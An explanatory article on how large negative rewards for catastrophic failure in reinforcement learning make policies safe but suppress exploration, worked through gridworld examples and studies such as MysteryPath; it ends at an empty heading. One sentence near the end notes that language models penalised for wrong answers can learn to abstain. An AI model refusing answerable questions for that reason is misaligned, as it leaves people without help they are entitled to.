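# Penalties for catastrophic failure in reinforcement learning and their cost to exploration

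## Rewards, penalties and exploration in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training changes its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. In many tasks some outcomes are far worse than a poor score, such as a helicopter hitting the ground or a robot arm striking a worker. Designers commonly give such outcomes a large negative reward. The size of this penalty affects both what the finished agent does and what it tries while it is still learning, and these two effects often conflict.

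### A small world with lava

Nine cells are enough to introduce the vocabulary.

| Shelter | Top middle | Top right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Ledge | Right |
| Start | Lava | Goal |

The agent begins each attempt, or episode, in the start cell. Its state is the cell it occupies, and its actions are the four moves up, down, left and right. A move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and every other move, including one into the lava, gives 0. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, enters the lava or has made 100 moves. Moves work as intended except on the ledge, where the agent has a one in ten chance of sliding down into the lava whichever move it chooses. No single move from the shelter leads to the lava or the ledge, so the agent can wait there safely.

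A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions. The quick policy goes up from the start, crosses the ledge and comes down on the goal in four moves. A more careful policy avoids the ledge by going round by the top row, which takes six moves. An agent could also walk to the shelter and stay there, bumping into the wall until time runs out.

Comparing policies takes a single score. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually discounted:

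return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first move, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each move it comes after the first. With γ = 0.9, the detour's return is 0.9⁵, or 0.590, because its reward comes on the sixth move. When the ledge route succeeds, the same reward comes on the fourth move, for a return of 0.9³, or 0.729. It succeeds nine times in ten, so its expected return is 0.656. Waiting in the shelter returns 0. With these rewards, the ledge route is the best policy, even though it ends in lava one time in ten.

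A value function gives the expected return from a state, or from an action in a state, under a given policy. Under the detour policy, the cell above the goal has value 1, the top right cell 0.9, the top middle cell 0.81, and so on back to 0.590 at the start. An agent that knew these values for the best policy could choose the move with the highest value without further planning.

### Learning by trying things

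The agent has no map and has to estimate the values from experience. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, keeps a table with an estimate Q for each action in each state. After every move it shifts one entry a little way towards what the move has just revealed:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state − old Q)

The learning rate α sets the size of the shift. With α = 0.1 and every estimate starting at 0, the first arrival at the goal from the cell above it raises the estimate for "down" in that cell to 0.1, and the second raises it to 0.19. The next time the agent enters that cell from the top right, the estimate for the move that brought it there rises too. Over repeated runs, the increases spread backwards from the goal along the route. Larger problems need a neural network instead of the table, and some algorithms adjust the policy directly, but all of them learn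 from the rewards that the agent's own moves produce.

This is why the agent must explore, or try actions that do not look best so far, to learn what they lead to. Suppose its first successes come from the detour along the top row. The estimates along the detour turn positive, while the estimate for stepping onto the ledge stays at 0. An agent that always took the best-looking action would then repeat the detour in every episode and never learn that the ledge route has the higher return.

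The simplest remedy is to act at random some of the time. An "ε-greedy" agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it estimates to be best. This requires no knowledge of the environment, and over enough episodes the agent tries everything within reach, including the lava.

Other algorithms keep the policy random, giving every action some probability, and add a small reward for entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions. The agent favors actions that seem better but still tries the others.

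An exploration bonus is extra reward for reaching states that are new to the agent, and it usually shrinks with repeated visits. In the grid, it would draw the agent along the top row before the agent had received any other reward there. A related algorithm, R-max, treats untried actions as though they gave high rewards.

None of these mechanisms takes danger into account. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observed that most exploration methods are "blind to the risk of actions". They divided the remedies into those that change what the agent optimises, for instance by judging a policy on its worst outcome instead of its average, and those that change how it explores, for instance by starting from a teacher's demonstrations. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed safe exploration among five practical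 research problems concerning accidents. They gave the example of a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They also wrote that exploration that follows a coherent plan over many steps could do more harm than random moves.

### Where the penalty enters

A catastrophic state is a state the designer wants the agent never to enter, and entering it usually ends the episode. In the grid it is the lava cell. The penalty size P is a positive number that the designer subtracts from the reward when the agent enters such a state:

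new reward = r − P if the move enters a catastrophic state, and r otherwise

For a whole policy this gives

expected return with penalty = expected return without penalty − P × (discounted probability of catastrophe)

where a catastrophe counts for less the later it comes. On the ledge route the fall has probability 0.1 and happens on the third move, so the discounted probability is 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081. The route is now worth 0.656 − 0.081P. The detour stays at 0.590 and waiting stays at 0, whatever the size of P.

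Designers try a penalty first because it changes only the reward, often in a single line of the environment's code, and leaves the update rule above as it is. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) defends this approach against the main alternative, which is to maximise return while keeping a separately measured cost under a limit. The paper objects that this alternative requires a new learning objective and a second signal that can be as hard to design as the reward, whereas a better reward function would work with existing algorithms.

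The designer has to know what to penalise, whatever the value of P. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box. A negative reward for breaking the vase is easy to add, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and a designer may not be able to list every such harm in advance.

### Safe after training and safe during training

"Safe" can mean that a trained policy avoids catastrophe or that few catastrophes happen during training, and neither guarantees the other. García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning to include safety "during the learning and/or deployment processes", so a method can qualify by providing either one.

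Suppose the agent in the grid has learned the detour perfectly but still explores with ε = 0.1. On the first move of each episode, it steps right, into the lava, with probability 0.1 × ¼, or once in forty episodes on average. Over ten thousand more episodes, it would fall about 250 times on the first move alone. With exploration turned off, the same agent would never fall again.

A penalty mainly affects the policy the agent has after training. An agent that starts with all its estimates at 0 has no reason to avoid the lava until it has fallen in, because P changes the estimates only after a fall. Raising P makes each fall change the estimates more, but it cannot prevent the first one. A first failure matters less in a simulator, where a crash uses up some computing time, than on a real machine, where it may destroy the machine or injure someone.

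Contests and benchmarks have not always counted both final performance and failures during learning. García and Fernández recount that in the helicopter event of a 2009 reinforcement learning competition, crashes carried large negative rewards, but the organisers judged entries on performance after the learning phase. The winner began from neural networks that copied error-free teacher policies, which also reduced crashes during learning. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed reporting the return and safety cost of the final policy separately from a cost rate, the total cost of the training run divided by its number of steps.

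In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show that a policy can become safer during training while still accumulating many violations. They trained a simulated two-wheeled car to drive to a goal among pillars and, in another task, to circle at speed inside a square wall. One version used a standard algorithm in which a collision simply ended the episode, a mild deterrent because the car then lost all later reward. Its running total of violations levelled off as training went on, so the policy was becoming safer, but on the circling task it had by then accumulated more violations than any other method tested. Another version had a safety filter, a program that overrides dangerous actions before the car carries them out. When the filter simulated ahead to check that the car could still come to a safe stop, there were no violations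 in five training runs on each task, and the final return matched or beat that of the unfiltered car.

A policy trained behind a filter may keep proposing dangerous actions, because the filter replaces them before they do harm. Oh and colleagues therefore keep the filter in place after training. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a training method that keeps the agent in states that confidence bounds certify as safe, with a proven upper limit on the number of moves the exploration takes.

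Even for the finished policy, researchers define safety differently. Oh and colleagues use the stricter definition, which requires the probability of catastrophe to be exactly zero. Nangue Tasse and colleagues call a policy safe if it makes that probability as small as possible, and they compare only policies that are certain to finish, whether at a goal or in an unsafe state. In the grid, the detour meets both definitions, but if a wall blocks the top row, the two give different results. Waiting in the shelter has zero risk, so it is safe by the first definition, but the second excludes it because it never finishes. Crossing the ledge then counts as safe by the second definition, even though it leads to a fall one time in ten.

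### Too small and too large

With P = 0.5 the ledge route is still worth 0.616 against 0.590 for the detour, so even an agent that has learned everything perfectly will keep crossing the ledge and falling one time in ten. With P = 1 the ledge route is worth only 0.575, and the agent takes the detour. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of test environments, illustrates the same problem with a self-driving car that earns a sum for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the payment per trip is high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly.

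Setting P at a million can keep an agent from finding the detour, even though the detour's return does not depend on P. While the agent is still learning, its early attempts near the lava bring heavy penalties, and staying in the shelter brings none. Ray and colleagues note that too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, while too severe a one may leave the agent unable to learn anything. They add that designers have no formula for turning a desired level of safety into the right trade-off before training starts.

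Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested lava penalties between 0 and 5 in a lava grid of their own. The agent received 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for each step, and a random action replaced its chosen one a quarter of the time. It learned policies that ended up in the lava when the penalty was small, and large penalties made it take longer to settle on a policy.

Penalties can slow learning or, worse, keep an agent from learning a task at all. In one task in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), a small penalty for each step off a path left the best policy unchanged, yet the agents stayed in unpenalized states and never completed the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in network control, where a policy may never try a backup route because doing so loses some data in the short run.

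A much larger penalty does not always make an agent as safe as intended. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), an obstacle-avoidance study, the agent could pass through a pillar for a penalty of only 0.2 per step. Raising that penalty to 5 and then to 10 did not reproduce the effect of the study's own method, which adds a reward term based on an artificial potential field. A still larger penalty might have come closer, but it "may also overwhelm the goal-reaching signal".

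## How large a penalty must be to make avoidance optimal

A catastrophe usually ends the episode, so the agent loses every reward it would have received later, even before the designer subtracts a penalty. This loss deters failure if those rewards are positive, but if they are negative, the agent can escape them by failing.

### What ending an episode is worth

Consider a task without a time limit in which every step brings a reward of −1, and let γ = 0.99. An agent that survives forever has a return of

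−1 − 0.99 − 0.99² − … = −1 / (1 − 0.99) = −100

Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 per step and an episode lasts 100 steps unless the agent crashes. Surviving returns −100, while crashing on the first move ends the episode with a return of 0, so the best policy is to crash immediately. A one-off penalty for crashing must exceed 100 to make survival the better choice. If each step gives +1 instead, surviving returns +100 and the agent avoids crashing without any penalty.

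These two tasks differ only by a constant added to the reward for each step. In a task that always runs for the same number of steps, such a constant doesn't change which policy is best. When failure can end the episode early, adding b to the reward for each step survived raises the value of surviving by b/(1 − γ), or 100b here, and lowers the required penalty by the same amount.

Simulated walking robots often receive an "alive bonus", a constant reward for each step on which they have not fallen over. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, removed this bonus from their test tasks because it builds the safety objective into the task reward. With the bonus in place, an experimenter cannot tell how much of the robot's caution comes from the penalty.

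Ending episodes early can also replace an explicit limit on failures. *MOPA*, a method for safe reinforcement learning, converts a constrained problem, which limits a separate cost, into one whose episodes end early, defined so that both have the same optimal value function. In the task with a reward of −1 per step, the optimal values could match only if termination itself gave a low enough reward.

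### Failures that become unavoidable before they happen

If a car is travelling too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian, no action can prevent the collision. Thomas and colleagues call such states irrecoverable. They assume the designer can list outright violations, such as the collision, but not irrecoverable states, because finding those requires knowing how the car moves. The penalty therefore has to deter the agent from entering an irrecoverable state, which may happen many steps before the agent receives the penalty.

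Their bound on the penalty assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, so each action in a state has only one possible result, and that a violation follows within H steps of an unsafe action, whatever the agent does next. For the car, H is the number of steps it needs to stop. Every ordinary reward lies between r_min and r_max. After a violation, the agent stays where it is and incurs the same penalty, P_step, at every step forever.

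Suppose the agent takes an unsafe action. At best it collects r_max for H steps and then pays P_step for the rest of time, which gives a return of at most

[r_max × (1 − γ^H) − P_step × γ^H] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever, and at worst it receives r_min at each step, for a return of at least r_min / (1 − γ). The safe action is certain to be better if the best unsafe return is below the worst safe one. Rearranging that inequality gives

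P_step > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 0.11 per step for H = 10 and 1.73 per step for H = 100. These penalties look small because the agent receives one at every step forever after a violation. If the designer ends the episode at the violation instead, the agent must receive a single penalty with the same discounted value, P = P_step / (1 − γ), which is 100 times as large.

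| Ordinary reward per step | One-off P for H = 10 | One-off P for H = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 110.6 | 273.2 |
| 0 to 1 | 10.6 | 173.2 |
| 1 to 2 | none needed | 73.2 |

The required penalty falls by exactly 100 from each row to the next because of the alive bonus. Within each column, the spread between the best and worst reward stays the same, and only the value of being alive changes.

Delay has a much stronger effect when it is long, because the agent discounts the penalty by γ^H and the designer has to divide the bound by the same factor to compensate. For rewards between 0 and 1, a delay of 1,000 steps raises the one-off bound to about 2.3 million. The bound is also pessimistic, because it compares the best conceivable unsafe future with the worst conceivable safe one, and few tasks offer both from the same state. A penalty above the bound is sufficient, but a smaller one may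 be too.

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, derive a bound that does not require H. Their agent decides at each moment whether an untrusted controller or a trusted backup steers a vehicle. They assume n states, deterministic dynamics and rewards that are never negative. An optimal policy can always take the same action each time it meets the same state, so if it ever fails, it fails before it has visited any state twice, and therefore within n steps. A penalty of

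P = r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

then outweighs everything the policy could earn before and after the failure, and its return is negative. Any safe policy has a return of at least 0. The sign of the best return therefore also reveals whether a safe policy exists.

Miller and colleagues replaced n, which is enormous for a continuous vehicle model, with the maximum number of steps in an episode in their experiments. With a discount factor of 0.995 and a reward of 1 per step, the formula gives a penalty of about 424 for the 150-step cruise-control task and about 1,485 for the 400-step tasks. They add that having an explicit figure helps in choosing a number format for training, since a very large penalty can be outside the range of a compact format.

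### Safe value functions

Both bounds show that a sufficient penalty exists, but they give little information about how the reward function affects its size. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) answer this question in *Safe Value Functions* using the viability kernel, a term from control theory for the set of all states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. A car at a moderate distance from the pedestrian is inside the kernel, but it leaves the kernel once it can no longer stop in time, even though it has not yet failed.

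An agent that starts inside the kernel needs to follow only one safety rule, which is never to leave. It will follow the rule if leaving is always worse than staying. Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite penalty achieves this if the dynamics are deterministic and there is an upper limit T on how long an agent can survive outside the kernel. In discrete time, any P above the following threshold is sufficient:

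P* = [R_out × (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay) / γ − V_min] / γ^T

R_out is the highest reward available outside the kernel. R_leave is the highest reward for a move that ends outside it, R_stay is the lowest reward for a move that ends inside, and V_min is the value of the worst state in the kernel under the best safe policy. The first term is the most an agent can still collect once it can no longer avoid failure. The other terms compare leaving the kernel with staying in it, and dividing by γ^T accounts for the delay before the penalty.

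Above this threshold, every optimal policy of the penalised problem is safe and has the highest return of any safe policy. Raising P further lowers the values of states outside the kernel but doesn't change those inside, because an optimal agent that starts inside never incurs the penalty.

A robot on a shelf loses reward at a rate of 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near edge, it gains reward at the same rate while it falls. Falling therefore earns more than crossing unless the penalty for hitting the floor is large enough. The shelf has length 1, the robot moves at speed 0.2 and the fall lasts 1 unit of time. If discounting reduces a reward to about 37% of its value over 1 unit of time, the penalty must exceed 4.4 to make crossing optimal. If the fall lasts 5 units, the penalty must exceed about 295.

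Making the agent more far-sighted lowers the threshold only up to a point. For the one-unit fall, the threshold is about 59 if rewards lose their value five times as fast. It is lowest at moderate discounting and rises back to 5.9 if rewards lose their value a hundred times as slowly, because the robot then gives more weight to the costs of crossing the shelf. Massiani and colleagues conclude from the delay that if one doomed state leads to another, the designer should penalise the earlier one.

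In their second example, a satellite has to hold a certain distance from a planet without crashing or drifting out of radio range. They divided its positions and speeds into a grid of 401 by 301 points, set γ at 0.6 and calculated the value functions numerically. With a reward of 1 for being at rest at the right distance and 0 everywhere else, any penalty P above 0 was enough, because the satellite could earn the reward only by staying viable.

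The required penalty rose to 111 when the satellite received a reward of 1 for being near the right distance at any speed, because it could then collect reward while moving too fast to be saved. A different reward, which subtracted 1 for high speed and a further amount for using the thruster, required a penalty of 136. Both kept individual rewards at around 1 but needed a penalty more than a hundred times as large. Designers add terms like these to give the agent more frequent guidance. Positive rewards inside the kernel and negative rewards outside it never raise the required penalty, but designers seldom know exactly where the kernel's boundary lies.

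The theorem concerns the exact optimum, which limits its use in training. Massiani and colleagues warn that an arbitrarily large penalty may lead to poor exploration and make the problem ill-conditioned, meaning that small numerical errors produce large errors in the answer. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. They also note that their argument fails when a neural network represents the value function. A network shares its parameters across states, so a huge negative value just outside the kernel can distort the estimates just inside it. None of their theorems shows that a finite penalty is enough in that case.

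### The Minmax penalty

In many environments no policy is certain to avoid failure, so the viability kernel is empty. *ROSARL* therefore asks only that a policy make failure as unlikely as possible. The paper looks for a single reward for unsafe states that produces safe policies whatever the task. It calls this the Minmax penalty and gives the formula

(R_min − R_max) × D / C

where R_min and R_max bound the ordinary rewards. The result is a negative reward, so P is the same number without the minus sign.

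The diameter D and the controllability C of an environment are both defined over policies that always take the same action in a given state and are certain to finish, whether at a goal or in an unsafe state. D is the longest average time that any of these policies takes to finish, from any starting state. C is the smallest probability above zero with which any of them finishes safely. If every policy that can finish safely is certain to do so, C is 1.

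The problem can be worked out by hand in a small chain walk, an environment where the agent moves along a short line of states. From the start, the agent can walk to a middle state or step into a hole. From the middle, it can only walk to the goal. Each walking move gives a reward of −1, entering the hole gives −P instead, and there is no discounting.

Walking takes two moves and returns −2, while entering the hole returns −P, so walking is optimal when P is above 2. The formula gives the same threshold of 2, since rewards range from −1 to 0, the diameter is 2 and the controllability is 1. If each walking move leaves the agent in place half the time, the walk takes four moves on average, and both calculations give a threshold of 4.

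If walking moves work reliably again, except that the move from the middle ends in the hole half the time, controllability falls to 0.5 and the formula again gives 4. The formula divides by C because the better policy now also receives the penalty half the time, so only half of P separates the two choices. However, the exact threshold is 3, because walking returns −1.5 − 0.5P, which is above −P when P exceeds 3. The formula gives a
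higher value because it also subtracts 1 for the move into the hole, which in fact brings only the penalty.

The second part of the theorem states that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe for every reward function. This cannot be right, as a variant of the reliable chain shows, in which walking has a reward of 0 and only standing still at the start has a reward of −1. Rewards still range from −1 to 0, and the formula still gives a penalty of 2, but the agent prefers the goal to the hole at P = 0.1. A small penalty can be enough when the rewards already favour the safe goal, as they did for the satellite that earned reward only at its target.

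A weaker claim would be that, for some reward function, every smaller penalty is unsafe. This is true in the reliable chain, where a reward of −1 for each walking move makes the full penalty of 2 necessary, but false in the slippery chain, where a penalty of 3.5 is enough for any rewards in the permitted range.

In a 2024 poster, Nangue Tasse and colleagues dropped their earlier exact formula. They define the Minmax penalty as the smallest one that leads to safe optimal policies regardless of the task rewards, and use diameter and controllability only to bound it from above and below. They also state that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every large environment. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) instead sets the penalty during training, from the difference between the agent's highest and lowest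 value estimates.

### Why chance rules out a universal number

Adding a shortcut to the reliable chain shows a more serious problem with the formula. The shortcut takes the agent from the start to the goal in one move, but one time in a thousand it ends in the hole instead. Walking is still safe and returns −2. The shortcut returns −0.999 − 0.001P, so the agent prefers walking only if P is above 1,001. Since the diameter is still 2 and the controllability is 0.999, the formula gives a penalty of about 2. As the shortcut becomes safer, the penalty needed to make the agent avoid it grows without limit, while the formula's answer stays near 2.

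The quantity that matters is the difference in risk between the policies. Suppose a risky policy has a higher return than a safer one, before any penalty, and fails more often by a probability η. The penalty costs the risky policy ηP more, so the agent chooses the safer one only if

P > difference in return / η

With discounting, η is the difference between the discounted probabilities of failure. In the lava grid of the previous section, the threshold is the ledge route's advantage in return over the detour, divided by the discounted probability of falling from the ledge. This gives 0.81, so the agent crossed the ledge at P = 0.5 and took the detour at P = 1.

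If the chance of sliding off the ledge is s instead of one in ten and the rest of the grid is unchanged, the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.171/s − 0.9. The penalty has to exceed 170 when the agent slides one time in a thousand, and about 171,000 when it slides one time in a million. No penalty fixed in advance is large enough for every environment, because s can always be smaller.

The same ratio shows how much risk an agent will accept under a given penalty. With P = 1,000, the agent will accept an extra one in a thousand chance of catastrophe for anything worth more than 1 unit of return. A designer may find that trade acceptable when s is tiny, but the agent applies the same rate to every risk it meets, which is a different aim from making the risk as small as possible.

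A penalty also works poorly when the designer wants to allow a limited amount of risk. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, the agent can stay safe for no reward or take a rewarded action that leads to failure, and the designer tolerates failure up to a limit. The best policy within that limit takes the dangerous action with probability 0.1. But the agent always takes that action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions has the same return, so the agent has no reason to prefer the one the designer wants.

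Extending the earlier guarantees to random dynamics runs into the same difficulty. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues call an action p-safe if the agent can then keep its chance of ever failing below p. They assume that every other action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q, whatever the agent does next. Their penalty formula divides by qγ^H − p, which must be positive, so the dangerous actions have to be clearly more dangerous than the safe ones.

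With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, H = 10 and p = 0.01, the formula gives a one-off penalty of about 124 if q is 0.5 and about 12,000 if q is 0.02. The extension is useful only in environments where actions fall into two well-separated groups, and there q can exceed p. According to the appendix, q can never exceed p, but if that were so, qγ^H − p would always be negative and no penalty would satisfy the condition.

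Miller and colleagues use a different method to obtain a finite penalty for random dynamics, provided that some policy has no risk. They divide their formula by the smallest probability of any path of n steps, so that even the rarest failure outweighs any reward the agent could earn. In the worst case they estimate this probability as bⁿ, where b is the smallest probability of any single transition. For the nine-cell lava grid, with b = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the resulting penalty is about 26 billion, while the true threshold for an agent at the start is 0.81. The larger penalty guarantees a safe optimum but is of little use to a designer who has to train the agent.

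### Policies that remain random

All these results concern an agent that always takes its best action. An agent trained with a reward for entropy can keep choosing actions at random after training. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory of safe value functions to such agents, again for deterministic dynamics. A number called the temperature sets how much entropy counts relative to reward.

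The optimal policy then gives each action a probability proportional to

exp(value of the action / temperature)

where the value includes future entropy as well as future reward. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so the policy gives every action some probability, including the one that steps off a cliff. No finite penalty makes it perfectly safe.

The 2025 theorem guarantees approximate safety. For any δ above 0, a large enough finite penalty ensures that the policy gives each action leaving the viability kernel a probability of at most δ. A large enough penalty also brings the whole policy as close as desired to the best entropy-seeking policy that never leaves the kernel. The designer can get exact safety by using the policy's mode, which always takes the most probable action and never leaves the kernel once the penalty exceeds some finite value.

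Suppose the agent stands at an edge with one safe action and one fatal action. To keep the probability of choosing the fatal action below one in a thousand, the safe action's value must exceed the fatal action's by about 6.9 times the temperature. For one in a million, it must exceed it by about 13.8 times the temperature. Doubling the temperature doubles the required difference. In a gridworld experiment, a rising temperature eventually overcame any fixed penalty.

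The limit δ also applies to each choice, not to the whole episode. An agent that faces the edge 1,000 times, with a one in a thousand chance of stepping off each time, has a 63% chance of falling at least once.

Rewarding entropy encourages the agent to stay away from danger. Away from the cliff, the agent has four usable actions and can reach an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39. Next to the cliff, it has only three and can reach 1.10. States that lead towards the cliff also become less valuable, because they bring the agent closer to places where it has fewer usable actions. In the gridworld, higher temperatures moved the most probable path away from the cliff and made it longer.

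A simulated pendulum was also trained to lean towards 40 degrees from upright, an angle it could not hold, with a penalty of 90 for passing 90 degrees. At higher temperatures it learned to stand closer to upright, and the mode of its policy withstood stronger random disturbances than the agent had met in training. A one-legged hopping robot, with a penalty of 500 for unhealthy positions, also became more robust. But at high temperatures, some training runs produced a robot that stood still and collected its reward for staying healthy.

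## How penalties suppress exploration and slow learning

A penalty that makes the best policy safe can also keep an agent from ever finding that policy. Suppose a robot can either wait, which earns nothing, or try for a goal worth 10. Before training, it reaches the goal in 1% of its attempts and fails catastrophically in 50%. The remaining attempts run out of time and earn nothing. On average, an attempt is worth

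0.01 × 10 − 0.5 × P = 0.1 − 0.5P

so trying beats waiting only if P is below 0.2.

After training, the robot has learned a safe route that always reaches the goal, for a reward of 10, and a shortcut that gives a reward of 12 but ends in catastrophe 5% of the time. The shortcut is worth 0.95 × 12 − 0.05P, or 11.4 − 0.05P, which is less than 10 only if P is above 28. But the untrained robot does better by trying than by waiting only if P is below 0.2, so no constant P works both before and after training. With P = 30, the trained robot takes the safe route, but the untrained robot loses 14.9 on an average attempt and learns to wait.

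For a goal of value V, trying beats waiting when

P < V × (chance of success / chance of failure)

With a penalty of P = 30 for failure and a reward of V = 10 for success, the robot must succeed more than three times as often as it fails before trying has a higher expected reward than not trying, but it starts out failing fifty times as often as it succeeds. Some designers therefore begin with a small penalty and raise it as the agent improves.

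The robot also has to estimate these averages from its own attempts. In its first 20 attempts, it fails about ten times and has an 82% chance of never reaching the goal. If it never does, it estimates that trying has negative value for any P above 0, including values below 0.2. If it then stops trying, it gathers no more evidence and the estimate stays wrong.

How much a penalty suppresses exploration also depends on the algorithm. Q-learning values a state by its best action, so once the agent has learned which move leads into the lava, that move no longer lowers the value of the cell beside it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, instead values a state by the return the current policy gets from there. If that policy still picks at random among four moves and one is fatal, the expected penalty from the next move alone is P/4. The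 agent can therefore learn to avoid the whole area before it learns to move safely within it.

### A penalty of 1/128

The August 2026 study *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* measured how a small penalty affects exploration in a game called MysteryPath. The agent sees its own position and the goal, but not the path between them. A step off the path counts as a fall and sends the agent back to the start. Each episode has a new path and lasts at most 128 steps. The path doesn't change during an episode, so the agent can find safe steps by trial and error, remember them and get further on each attempt.

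Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. In the penalised version of the game, each fall subtracts 1/128, so an agent that fell at every step of an episode would lose 1 in total. The researchers describe the best policy as unchanged, because falls are avoidable. Strictly, that is true only for an agent that already knows the path, since one that has to find it will fall a few times. But the penalty is still far too small to make giving up the better choice. The best agents in the penalised game reached the goal in about 60% of episodes and fell about seven times per episode, for a net return of roughly 0.55 before discounting, compared with 0 for standing still.

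The researchers trained six neural network architectures with PPO, five with some form of memory and one without. Each had ten training runs of 20 million steps. The comparison changed only the reward. The table gives the success rate late in training.

| Architecture | No penalty | Penalty | Penalty and E3B | Penalty and NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
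| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

With the penalty and no exploration bonus, every architecture dropped to 0.00. For the last 80% of training, the typical agent never fell and never reached the goal, and its episodes ran the full 128 steps. It kept moving at random, but only among cells it had found to be safe. PPO's small reward for entropy did not help, because random moves inside the safe area already earned it.

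The penalty makes stopping a good choice for an untrained agent. If the agent falls on a quarter of its steps, it loses 0.25 per episode. That is more than any of these architectures earned after full training with neither the penalty nor a bonus.

A reward for revisiting cells can have the same effect as a penalty. In another version of the game, the agent received a reward one-tenth the size of the penalty each time it re-entered a cell. Success for the five memory architectures fell to between 0.02 and 0.07, although an agent that only revisited cells could never earn more than about 0.16. The penalty and the revisiting reward both made familiar cells slightly more attractive than unfamiliar ones, at a stage when unfamiliar cells had yielded almost no reward.

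### How the exploration bonuses restored learning

The two bonuses in the table reward novelty within an episode. E3B gives a reward at every step, which is larger the more the current observation differs from earlier ones in the episode. NovelD gives one only on the first visit to a state in an episode, and only if that state is more novel than the one before. With either bonus, RetNet and GatedDeltaNet did about as well in the game with the penalty as without it.

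Averaged over all steps, E3B's bonus was 2.6 times the size of the penalty and NovelD's was only 0.3 times. The researchers conclude that a bonus does not have to be larger than the penalty to restore exploration. But NovelD gives a bonus on only some steps, and if those were fewer than about three in ten, its average bonus on those steps was larger than the penalty. NovelD's bonus could therefore have exceeded the penalty on the steps that led to new states.

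An appendix traces the collapse to a lack of data. Without a bonus, the GRU and GatedDeltaNet agents never reached the goal in 20 million steps in any of three runs each, so they had no success to learn from. With a bonus, agents with the same architectures first reached it after 337 to 9,376 steps.

The bonus is unlikely to explain these early successes. Training ran 16 copies of the game in parallel and updated the agent after 512 steps in each, so the first update came at 8,192 steps. Eleven of the twelve first successes came before that, when a bonus could not yet have changed the agent's behaviour. Agents without a bonus started out just as random and should have reached the goal about as soon. Either the step counts mean something else, or agents without a bonus also reached the goal a few times and the penalties outweighed those successes. Neither possibility changes the success rates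 in the table.

The bonuses also made agents fall again. In the penalised game, GatedDeltaNet agents fell zero times per episode without a bonus and seven times with E3B. GRU agents with E3B fell 14 times per episode and reached the goal in only about a fifth of episodes. In a game, falls have no consequence beyond the penalty. If each fall damaged a machine, the bonus would lead to a more capable final policy but also a large number of accidents.

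### Why a matched penalty did no harm in another task

The same researchers tried a similar penalty in MemoryS13, a small maze. The agent starts near an object, walks down a corridor to a junction and has to choose the matching object. The penalty for each move is again one divided by the maximum episode length, here 845 steps. In the version where the agent sees only the nearest cells, GRU, LSTM and RetNet chose correctly about half the time with or without the penalty, about the same as guessing. With the penalty, GatedDeltaNet fell from 0.76 to 0.68 and Mamba-2 from 0.86 to 0.79, both small changes compared with the spread between runs.

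The paper attributes the difference to MemoryS13 having no state where an agent can settle without penalty, whereas MysteryPath had safe cells. However, the paper's appendix describes a "done" action that carries no penalty, and an agent could repeat it until time runs out. In both tasks, therefore, an agent could avoid penalties by doing nothing.

A better explanation is that attempting the task in MemoryS13 brought a net reward even early in training. An agent that ignores the first object and guesses at the junction is right half the time, so it earns an average reward of 0.5 before penalties. With a penalty of 1/845 per move, its average return is positive if it reaches the junction in fewer than about 420 moves. In MysteryPath, an unskilled agent almost never reaches the goal and is penalized for every mistake on the way.

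The effect of P therefore depends on its size relative to the return the agent can currently expect from exploring. The theory of sufficient penalties compares P with the returns of fully trained policies, which is the right comparison for the final choice between a safe route and a risky one. For an agent that can't yet follow either route, the relevant comparison is with its much lower early returns. Language models that lose reward for wrong answers can learn to abstain for the same reason.

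### Rare penalties take many samples to learn

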